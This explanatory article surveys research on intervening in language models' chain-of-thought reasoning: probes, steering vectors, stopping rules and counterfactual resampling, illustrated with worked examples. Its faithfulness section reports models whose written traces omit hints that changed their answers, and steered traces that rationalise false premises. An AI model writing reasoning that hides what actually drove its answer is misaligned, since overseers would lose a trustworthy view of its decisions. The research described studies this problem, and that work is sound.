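# Intervening on how language models carry out chain-of-thought reasoning

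## Reasoning traces and the ways to intervene on them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers a question. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a hard mathematics problem, it can run to thousands of words and include plans, calculations, second thoughts and rechecks. Researchers intervene on traces by changing something while the model is still generating, partly to get more correct answers with fewer words and partly to find out which parts of the working affect the answer.

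In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with public weights, how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by counting four bits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. At sentence 13 of the trace, it starts converting the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and from that arrives at 19, which is correct (the leading 6 is 110 in binary, three bits rather than four). It doesn't explain why 20 was wrong until sentence 66, after much rechecking. This trace is short compared with the study's 20 traces, which averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

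### How a model generates a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. So once the trace contains "that makes 20 bits", those words are input to everything that follows, just as the question is, whether or not the figure is right. The thinking phase usually ends when the model emits a closing marker, and the model then writes its answer.

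At each step, the text passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes one vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state at that token and layer. The model in the example has 48 layers, so a trace of 4,200 tokens produces about 200,000 hidden states. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps of inference fit into a single pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mechanisms involved, describes written-out reasoning as a way around this limit, because the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back, and use the whole stack again for the next step.

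People exploited this before reasoning models existed. Maxwell Nye and colleagues tried "scratchpads" for intermediate computations, mostly on programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Wei, Wang and colleagues then put a handful of worked examples into the prompt in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In one test problem, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only the answers, but when they included worked steps, it wrote out the two steps and answered 9. The benefit appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Two controls gave about the same accuracy as no steps: replacing the steps with a row of dots, and placing the chain of thought after the answer. So extra tokens alone didn't help, and neither did reasoning that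 came too late to affect the answer.

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both companies had used reinforcement learning to make their models write long traces by default, without worked examples in the prompt. Users can often cap the length of the thinking phase, although *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cautions that the actual length follows the requested budget only loosely. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five distilled R1 models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, and the ordinary ones averaged 14.4.

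### One arithmetic problem and four instruments

A jacket costs 80 euros. The shop raises the price by 25 percent, then cuts the new price by 25 percent. What does the jacket cost now? The answer is 75 euros, because the cut applies to the raised price of 100 euros. Two tempting wrong answers are 80, which comes from assuming that the rise and the cut cancel, and 100, which comes from forgetting the cut.

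A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads some property off a hidden state. On the jacket problem, a probe might indicate at the tenth token of the trace that the model is heading for 80. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written output flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a 53-point gap, which is a bit loose because a ranking score and a detection rate are different quantities. The results still show that information can be easy to read from the hidden states and yet fail to govern what the model writes.

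A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states during generation to change its behaviour. To get one for backtracking (giving up or revising earlier work in the same trace), they can average the hidden states at sentences that backtrack and subtract the average at other sentences. The vector works if adding it during the jacket trace produces more sentences like "Wait, the cut applies to the new price".

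Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them, where p is a token's probability. After "80 × 1.25 =", one token might have 99% of the probability and another 1%, which gives an entropy of 0.08 bits. If "So" and "Wait" each have a 50% probability at the start of the next sentence, the entropy is 1 bit.

A rollout is one complete sampled continuation from a given point, and resampling means generating many rollouts from the same point. Suppose eight rollouts start just after the number 100 in the trace, and five of them end on the correct answer, 75. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V of a state as the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, so here V = 5/8. It also computes the entropy of the eight answers. A trace that is going well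 moves towards a value of 1 and an answer entropy of 0, at which point every rollout gives the correct answer.

### Answer belief and execution

Suppose the hidden states favour 80 from the first token of the jacket trace. The trace may still compute 80 × 1.25 = 100 correctly. It then adds that a 25 percent cut undoes a 25 percent rise, and ends on 80. Rechecking the multiplication won't help, because the multiplication was fine. The thing to change here is the answer belief: the information in the hidden states about which answer is right or about to come out. (The term is functional and makes no claim about minds.)

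Now suppose that nothing favours 80. The trace again reaches 100, and the text contains the new price and the instruction to cut it by a quarter, which is everything needed for the last step. But the model rechecks 80 × 1.25 for three sentences, then stops and answers 100. This is a failure of execution, which covers which operation comes next and when the model checks its work, abandons a line of reasoning or stops. A nudge such as "now apply the second change" could fix it without adding any new facts.

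The two can overlap. A strong lean towards 80 may cause the model to skip the check that would expose it. Conversely, once the model writes "so the jacket costs 100", that sentence becomes input and can create an answer belief that wasn't there before. Delaying the stop may therefore also shift the belief, and shifting the belief may change when the trace stops.

Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between execution and knowledge bottlenecks, and test for it by resampling. At an execution bottleneck, the model can reach the solution by its own reasoning but doesn't do so reliably. At a knowledge bottleneck, it lacks information that further reasoning won't recover. They call a state execution-like if any resampled rollout from it is correct, and knowledge-like if none is. On knowledge-like states taken from failed traces, inserting "Wait, let me double-check." or similar phrases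 raised the value modestly. A relevant hint from a stronger model raised it far more, while hints written for unrelated problems did little.

The test has two weaknesses here. It can't distinguish a firm wrong belief from a missing fact, because both would give a value of zero. The sorting also depends on the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, a state whose true success rate is 10% will show no successes about 43% of the time.

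Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, argue that many failures on long problems come from poor control of the reasoning process. They describe the model as proposing candidate next steps, while control determines whether to commit, verify, branch, roll back or abstain. They write the error after each step as e(t+1) = J·e(t) + ε, where J is the factor by which the step multiplies the error it inherits and ε is the new error it adds. An early error shrinks if J stays below one and can grow if J exceeds one. They offer the equation as a framework for analysis and don't estimate J for any real model.

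### Where one can intervene

An intervention can act on a model's chain-of-thought reasoning in five places: the prompt, the text of the trace, the hidden states, the choice of the next token, and the rule that stops the trace.

The prompt is the easiest place to intervene, and it can contain anything from a general instruction to most of a solution. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B half of a stronger model's trace, then all of it, then the trace plus the answer. Accuracy rose at each stage, and the output got much shorter. A prompt's effect doesn't have to come from its literal meaning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) edited the training data, after which prompting with "Think duck duck goose" gave about the same accuracy as prompting with "Think step by step".

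Editing the text of the trace relies on the feedback loop. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places a hint at the start of the trace, and the model continues as though it had written the hint itself. This edit is off-policy because the text comes from outside the model. An on-policy edit selects among passages that the model generated, for instance by resampling a sentence until the model produces a different one. The effect of an edit also depends on its position. The training-data study inserted cues at various paragraphs of Olmo-3-7B's responses to mathematics problems. Every insertion initially pushed the hidden states towards those of reasoning traces in the training data, but only insertions at paragraphs 1 and 2 sustained the shift over the next 128 tokens.

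Only someone with a model's weights can access its hidden states, so outside researchers mostly work on open-weight models. They can add a steering vector to a state or replace the state. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies the state at one token of a written-out solution into a run where the same model has to answer directly. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) points out that even an edit made only to the prompt's hidden states continues to affect later tokens, because the software caches the results of earlier computation.

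Researchers can ban some next tokens or make others more likely. Lee and colleagues banned nine expressions, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", to see how the same trace would continue without them. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), lists NoWait, which suppresses such words to save tokens, and another method that raises the probability of the end-of-thinking marker.

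A stopping rule intervenes on a trace only by ending it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the common loop, in which a verifier scores the trace so far at certain checkpoints, using hidden states, entropy or a trial answer. If the score satisfies the rule, the software appends the end-of-thinking marker and the model answers; if not, the trace continues. One such method, HALT-CoT, stops when the entropy over possible answers falls below a threshold. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that it used 15–30% fewer tokens on grade-school word problems and kept accuracy within about 0.4 points of the full trace. Even after the marker, however, the model may carry on deriving and checking in the space meant for the answer.

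### Measuring the effect

Most studies report accuracy and length. Measuring length is more complicated when a verifier elicits trial answers, because this uses extra tokens. Nguyen and colleagues counted those tokens when they compared ten stopping methods across five models and eight benchmarks, and they found that no method was consistently best. More reasoning can also do harm, because a trace can reach the right answer and then move to a wrong one.

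The change in accuracy also combines the answers an intervention corrects with those it breaks. Say a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and an intervention corrects 12 wrong answers and breaks 10 right ones. Accuracy rises by only two points, though 22 answers changed between right and wrong. Reporting both counts distinguishes an intervention that changes few answers from one that changes many but often breaks right ones. In the second case, it may help to gate the intervention so that it acts only when a detector predicts that the trace is failing.

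An intervention can easily break more answers than it corrects. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studies models that reach the correct answer in the trace and then, under adversarial pressure, output a wrong one. Anchoring the answer to the trace reduced such cases, but it broke more answers than it corrected on both sets of multiple-choice questions, and final accuracy fell.

### Faithfulness

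Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adopt a definition under which a reasoning trace is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nothing in the generation loop guarantees faithfulness. Training rewards likely text or correct answers, and the hidden states can contain a great deal that the model never writes out. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could often read the final answer from a model's activations well before the text committed to it, especially on easy questions.

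In the classic demonstration, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted markedly, but their chains of thought did not mention the suggestion, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. Reasoning models have the same problem. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites a 2025 result by Yanda Chen and colleagues that these models mention the hints they rely on in only a minority of cases.

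Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer changed when they cut its chain of thought short, inserted a mistake, paraphrased it, or replaced it with dots. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of easier science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Paraphrasing made little difference and dots brought no gain, which is evidence against the benefit coming from a hidden code in the wording or from extra computing time alone. The chains averaged four sentences and came from a chat assistant with no special training in reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about a trace of 144 sentences.

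Researchers still disagree about how much a hint's absence from a trace proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) grants that a faithful trace needn't describe every internal computation, but says the trace must include all the causally important factors, and a hint that changes the answer is surely one of those.

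A trace can be useful even when it is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied models trained on synthetic arithmetic problems with formally checkable steps. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never produced a valid trace, but they still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar types.

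Researchers can study how a trace unfolds without settling whether it reports the model's real computation. Either way, a sentence such as "let me convert to decimal" is input to every later token, and comparing rollouts with and without it will show its effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a suggestion by Mosh Levy and colleagues to treat the trace as "externalized computational state", which makes it more like scratch paper than an account of the model's reasoning.

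Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, also sort sentences by function, without assuming that they reflect the model's actual reasoning. They found that Llama3-70B often declared logical formulas satisfiable when they weren't. Its traces tried one assignment after another instead of proving that none could work. Asking the model to try again corrected 6 of 52 such errors, while asking it to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions corrected 44. The second request was also longer and more detailed, which may account for some of the difference, and an external solver had identified which failures to rerun. Sourav and Balwani add that the result doesn't show the model knew the correct answer all along.

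## Steering the answer a model already holds

Suppose a probe indicates, before the model begins its trace on the jacket problem, that it will answer 80 euros. Researchers add a vector to the hidden states, and the model answers 100 instead. The jacket costs 75, so they have changed the answer without correcting it. Three claims about answer belief need separate evidence: that researchers can read an answer from the hidden states, that they can change it, and that they can make it correct. The evidence for reading is strong. Changing the answer works well in some models and hardly at all in others, and attempts to correct answers by steering have mostly failed.

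### Reading the answer before the trace

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models that hadn't had the reinforcement learning that produces long traces. These were Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The models answered yes/no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism (a man at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether a conclusion follows from statements about the order of some objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

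Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the final colon, before the model had written anything. Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the states that preceded a yes and those that preceded a no, then computed the difference, w = mean(yes) − mean(no). They scored each new question by how closely its hidden state pointed in the direction of w. They shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B) so that w couldn't simply track a letter.

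| Task | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy gained from the trace (points) | Answers changed when dots replaced the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2% to 14% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0% to 2% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10% to 52% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0% to 20% |

The ranges cover the five models. Probes scored above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 pairs of model and task. They did worst on logical deduction, which was also where the trace could help most. Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% right without a trace and 89.6% with one. If a model works out the order of three books while it writes, a probe won't find much of an answer beforehand.

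The last column comes from a check on 50 correct answers per pair. Cox and colleagues take the low numbers as evidence that the answer usually exists before the trace. This test is less convincing than the probe, because on logical deduction the dots changed few answers even though the probes found little. The model still processes several tokens between the colon and its answer, and it may compute the answer there. An early answer can also be weak, since 52% to 78% of the anachronism answers changed when the researchers swapped in a trace that implied the opposite answer.

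### Flipping it

To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden state x at every token the model generated after the prompt, in the layer where the probe had worked best:

x̃ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the answer towards yes and a negative one towards no, and the strengths tested went up to 20 in each direction. The experiment used only questions the model had first answered correctly, so every flip along w turned a right answer into a wrong one.

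For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length as w but at right angles to it. In every model-task pair, w flipped more answers than the random vectors did. The random vectors' flip rate generally levelled off at around 50%, as one would expect if they had damaged the model so much that it was guessing on balanced yes/no questions. They flipped far fewer answers in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the gap was widest there. At high strengths, more and more outputs contained no readable answer, and most of the tests had to end early.

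The steered traces often gave reasons for the new answer. On a sports question, the trace stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and derived the steered answer from that false claim. Other traces stated the facts correctly but reached answers that contradicted them. One correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement that limes were the cheapest implausible. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern without steering, in an open-weight model whose reasoning was often locally sound while its answer did not follow from that reasoning.

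Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the flipped traces, then reclassify a random sample of 200. The two classifications agreed 81.5% of the time. In the first, 47 of the 200 traces had a false premise and a conclusion that followed from it, 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both faults. The classifier labelled the other five sound, which they shouldn't have been. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable premise takes intact reasoning, so steering can't merely have broken the model. That seems right for the 47. But over half the sample had both faults, and the share of such traces grew with steering strength, so some of the flips probably come from general damage to the model.

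It's also unclear whether the vector acts on a belief the model already holds or directly on the answer. The researchers added it at every generated token, including the tokens of the answer itself, so it may partly have pushed the model straight towards "(A)" or "(B)". Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate the two effects, but they leave that for later work. w also may not mean "my answer is no". When the researchers converted the vectors into vocabulary, they got general concepts such as "impossible", which happen to decide the answer on these tasks.

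In an appendix, Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it scored considerably lower than in the other models. Steering flipped hardly more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms, where the answer was easy to read. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the text of the trace. One model and one steering method can't establish that, but the result is a reason not to assume that the other models' flip rates apply to reasoning models.

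Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success steering reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could read the decision with high confidence before the trace began, and steering flipped it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. That range is so wide that it's hard to say what a typical reasoning model would do. Steering also made the deliberation longer, and when the decision changed, the trace often rationalised the change. Perhaps an action is easier to settle on before reasoning than the answer to a question.

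### When the model settles on an answer

An early answer can be steered only if the model has one, and on problems that need several steps it often doesn't. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this on small arithmetic problems with single-digit values, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each token position and layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the best probe for A was right 17.9% of the time before the chain of thought and 100% of the time during it. Even for B, which takes one addition, the best probe was right only 50.5% of the time beforehand. Across nine models, the highest accuracy for A before the chain of thought was 26%. Altering the hidden states over the chain of thought could change the final answer, while altering them over the problem statement didn't.

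Cox and colleagues also studied a Qwen 2.5 7B model and could read its answers on anachronisms almost perfectly in advance, so the timing depends heavily on the question. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion to Kudo and colleagues without probes, by cutting traces short after each step and asking for the answer immediately. The model could give the correct answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the trials it eventually got right.

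Writing a reasoning trace can affect a model's decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined models that decide whether to intervene or abstain. When the model reasoned first, its decision was barely easier to predict from the hidden states than from the text for most of the trace. By the end, the hidden states predicted it with an AUROC of 0.976. When a classifier answered without reasoning, its decision could be predicted with an AUROC of 0.997 before it wrote anything.

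Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, report different results across nine models and seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at a middle layer into next-token probabilities as though that layer were the last. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 at the end of a reasoning step, then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the recorded mismatches, the trace continued while the probability barely changed.

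Much of that text seems to have little effect. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, and replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, agreement varied widely by task, from 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems to 4.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B on a planning task. The measure also tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so a trace committed to a wrong answer would look uncommitted.

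To test whether the direction of the correct answer's token plays a causal role, Li and colleagues removed it from the hidden states. On the planning task, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 38% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Both figures are the largest effects among several strengths and layers, and the second comes from only 20 questions. Because they count answers that became wrong as well as answers that became right, they are evidence that the direction matters but don't show whether it could be used to fix mistakes.

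Some of the disagreement about timing comes from different definitions of commitment. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can detect signs of an answer that the model wouldn't yet give if stopped. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead computes the model's own probabilities over a fixed set of answers at each point before it states one, and defines commitment as the point where the model's preference becomes stable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) similarly requires the directly elicited answer to be correct at one step boundary and all later ones. In its arithmetic traces, this usually happened only near the end.

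A probe that seems to read the model's final answer may instead be picking up the option the trace is about to mention. For example, a trace that works through options A to D will soon write "B" whether or not B is the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends testing for the next mention and the final answer at the same position. This problem doesn't invalidate the early readings found by Boppana and colleagues. In Qwen3-8B, the final answer was strongly readable before the trace had written any option, and it also dominated the next mention in a test on general-knowledge questions that used their kind of probe.

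### Why a flip is not a correction

Adding w pushes the model towards answering yes to every question. This helps when the model was about to say no and the right answer is yes, but does harm when the right answer is no. The vector contains no information about which case applies, so someone has to know which answers are wrong before using it to correct them.

A detector could supply that information, but it would have to be rather good. Say a model answers a share p of yes/no questions correctly. A detector flags a share h of the wrong answers and, by mistake, a share f of the right ones. If steering flips every flagged answer, accuracy changes by

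h(1 − p) − f·p

With p = 0.8, h = 0.75 and f = 0.25, the flips correct 15 answers in every 100 and break 20. Accuracy falls by five points, even though the detector is far better than chance. To break even at this accuracy, the detector would have to flag wrong answers at four times the rate at which it flags right ones, and the required ratio rises with the model's accuracy.

Yes/no questions are easier to steer because moving the model away from the wrong answer leaves only the right one. On the jacket problem, a vector that suppresses 80 could produce 100 or any other number. The vector would have to promote 75 specifically, and constructing it on purpose would require already knowing the solution.

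The obvious solution is to look for a direction that represents correctness itself. If wrong traces differed consistently from right ones, a single vector might improve all the wrong ones, whatever their answers. This would require the hidden states to contain a correctness signal, and there is plenty of evidence that they do.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers in a reasoning model's trace were correct. The probes could do this even before the model had finished writing an answer. Stopping the trace once the probe predicted that an intermediate answer was correct saved 24% of the tokens without reducing performance. Without the probe, the model had often kept rechecking correct answers, so it made poor use of this information in deciding when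 to stop.

A probe can predict success even before the model starts writing. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for 444 programming tasks. From this state, a linear probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Since no program exists at that point, the probe may well be measuring how hard the task is for the model, and it isn't obvious how pushing the hidden states towards "easy task" would help the model write the code.

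A stronger signal can be less useful for selecting the correct answer. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared two ways of finding a correctness direction. One measures how the hidden state shifts when any answer follows a question, and the other measures the shift from incorrect answers to the correct one. The first gave a much more consistent signal, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 to 60 against 8 to 15 for the second, but most of that signal marked only the presence of an answer. The second was better at selecting the right answer in every configuration.

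A correctness probe can still be useful without changing any hidden states. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues sample several versions of a reasoning step and use a lightweight probe to choose which one to continue. The model has to generate a good step in at least one sample, and the probe only has to recognise it. Steering is more demanding because it has to make the model produce a step it otherwise wouldn't.

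### Steering towards correctness

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) steered a model along its correctness signal, which neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues did with theirs. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters, small enough to search thoroughly, to play a number puzzle they call ChainSearch. The model must combine some of six given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, it might first multiply 6 by 75 to get 450, then abandon that attempt, write BACK and restore the original six numbers. It then computes 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425, and ends with the full expression.

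A program can check at any point in the puzzle whether the target is still reachable without backtracking, so Nwadike and colleagues could label every intermediate state exactly, as well as the final answer. After training, the model solved 71.12% of 9,000 test problems, which left many failures to correct.

Probes could predict better than chance, early in the trace, whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The late figure is less impressive than it looks because the trace by then contains the arithmetic that shows whether the model has hit the target, so the probe can succeed by reading that result. An intervention would need a good signal during the first few moves, when the search can still change direction.

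The researchers built steering vectors in three ways: by using the probes' weights, by subtracting the average state of incorrect traces from that of correct ones, and by optimising a vector directly to make a correct final expression more likely. They varied where in the trace they steered, which part of the model, how strongly, and how many attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones). For each condition, they compared results on the same 256 or 512 problems with and without steering.

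In the main comparison on attention heads, no setting corrected more than five of 256 answers. The difference-of-averages vector corrected five but made four correct answers wrong, and the optimised vector corrected five but made three wrong. Net gains of one or two answers are too small to distinguish from luck. Steering all 22 heads with the probe's weights corrected three answers and made seven wrong. At the model's usual error rate, about 74 of the 256 answers would have been wrong without steering, so even the best settings left over 90% of the errors in place. More frequent steering changed more answers, mainly for the worse.

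The vectors changed the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, but not in any pattern that looked like better reasoning. A single vector would plausibly struggle because it makes the same fixed addition to the hidden states on every problem, while the right move, such as starting with 10 × 50 on the problem above, changes from one problem to the next.

The optimised vector failed because it was never trained to improve the model's search. Its training target was the correct answer, but the text of the trace stayed fixed during training, so the vector only had to raise the probability of the final expression. When the model then generated a new trace, it needed a better search to find the correct answer.

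A four-layer network with 3 million parameters, trained on one puzzle in a rigid format, may not represent correctness as a large model does, so it is unclear how far these results carry over. The network also has few layers left to act on a changed state. The steering was linear, adding a vector, but the researchers think correctness may need a nonlinear description. Because they controlled the training data, they could rule out memorisation, whereas Zhang and colleagues' probe may partly recognise memorised mathematics problems. They also tried to reproduce part of Zhang and colleagues' study on competition problems, but 56.7% of the traces ran past that study's limit of 10,000 tokens, which leaves open how the probe handles unfinished work.

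Steering for correctness has also failed in much larger models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which Liu (2026) studied on multiple-choice medical questions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*.

Liu looked for questions that the model got right in at least six of ten samples and studied the long traces in which it got them wrong. A probe separated these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, which is modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind.

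Liu then tried 29 configurations of linear steering, and none reliably raised accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. One vector, which represented what distinguished correct traces from all kinds of failure, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. In reruns of three conditions, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers. Two kinds of steering made between 2 and 3.6 correct answers wrong for every wrong answer they corrected. The answers also drifted towards a single option letter.

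Liu attributes this to overlap between the supposed failure direction and the general difference between correct and incorrect traces. About 88% of the direction coincided with that difference, so pushing along it may also disturb computation the model needs. A small nonlinear network that edited the hidden states did somewhat better. It corrected 140 answers and broke 104 that had been right, a gain of 2.8 points. A majority vote over ten samples gained 7.4 points but took about ten times the compute. The nonlinear result hints that editing hidden states can correct more answers than it breaks, though it comes from only one experiment.

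### The right value inside, the wrong value outside

Correction is most promising when the right value is already in the model's hidden states but the model outputs something else. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) call this a procedural hallucination, meaning that the model gets the answer wrong even though the prompt determines it unambiguously. In a typical test, the prompt assigns "apple" to one key and, after some filler text, "banana" to another. After more filler, it ends with a question about the first key's value. The model often outputs "banana", the more recent value.

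With filler sections of 256 tokens, Qwen 2.5 3B answered only 20% of these questions correctly in the probing experiment. When it named a wrong candidate, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct word 73.9% of the time, against about 2% for chance, while a probe on the middle layer recovered it only 8.3% of the time. The correct word therefore became easy to read only towards the end of the network, where few or no layers remain to use it. With 512 tokens of filler, the last-layer probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%. The researchers also copied hidden activity from successful runs into failed ones and found that, in late layers, attention tended to restore the correct word and the feed-forward blocks tended to corrupt it.

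To remedy this, the researchers repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, the number of correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400, a far larger correction than any steering vector achieved. But they wrote the right value into the text, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can be made to use a value found by a probe. They also designed controls that repeat an irrelevant or wrong assignment, but they report results only for the correct one.

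The tests are synthetic, and the model reads the value in the prompt instead of computing it in a long trace. When a trace has computed a useful value, software could repeat it later in the trace without knowing the final answer. In the jacket problem, it could insert "the new price is 100 euros" just before the model applies the cut. The copied price would have to be correct, and the model would still have to take a quarter off it.

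## Finding the sentences that determine the answer

To find out whether sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, where the model starts converting to decimal, affected the answer, researchers have to compare continuations that contain the sentence with continuations that don't. The sentence seems to have kept the model from a wrong answer, but the model might have reached the correct one, 19, some other way if it had written something else at that point.

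Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, made this comparison token by token. At each position in a GPT-3.5 response, they swapped in each likely alternative token and sampled new continuations from there. On one trivia question, the most common answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until token 34, when the answers converged on Mia Sara. They found many such forking tokens across seven tasks, and some were only punctuation marks. Doing this for every token of a long reasoning trace would take a huge amount of compute, so later work resamples whole sentences.

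### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues score a sentence by how much the final answers change when the model writes something else in its place. They call this counterfactual importance and estimate it as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and sample 100 rollouts. Each one begins with a replacement that the model chose itself.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and sample another 100 rollouts, all of which contain the original.
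3. From the first batch, discard the rollouts whose replacement means much the same as the original. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median for pairs of originals and replacements.
4. Compare the final answers in the remaining rollouts with those in the second batch.

If Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ its replacement, A′ the final answer without the original and A the final answer with it, the score is

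importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution, p, differs from another, q. It equals the sum of p log(p/q) over all answers and is zero when the distributions are identical.

Suppose the jacket trace has just reached the new price of 100 euros, and the next sentence is "Now I'll apply the cut to the new price." In 60 of the 100 rollouts from before this sentence, the model writes something with a different meaning. The answers come out like this:

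| Final answer | Without the sentence (60 rollouts) | With the sentence (100 rollouts) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 40% | 5% |
| 80 | 10% | 5% |

Using logarithms to base 2, the importance is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.05) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05) = −0.42 + 1.20 + 0.10 = 0.88 bits

The other 40 rollouts began with a paraphrase, such as "Next, take 25 percent off 100". Suppose their answers matched the right-hand column. Without step 3, they would count as rollouts that lack the sentence. The left-hand column would then be 66%, 26% and 8%, and the score would fall to 0.38 bits just because the model often produces an equivalent sentence anyway.

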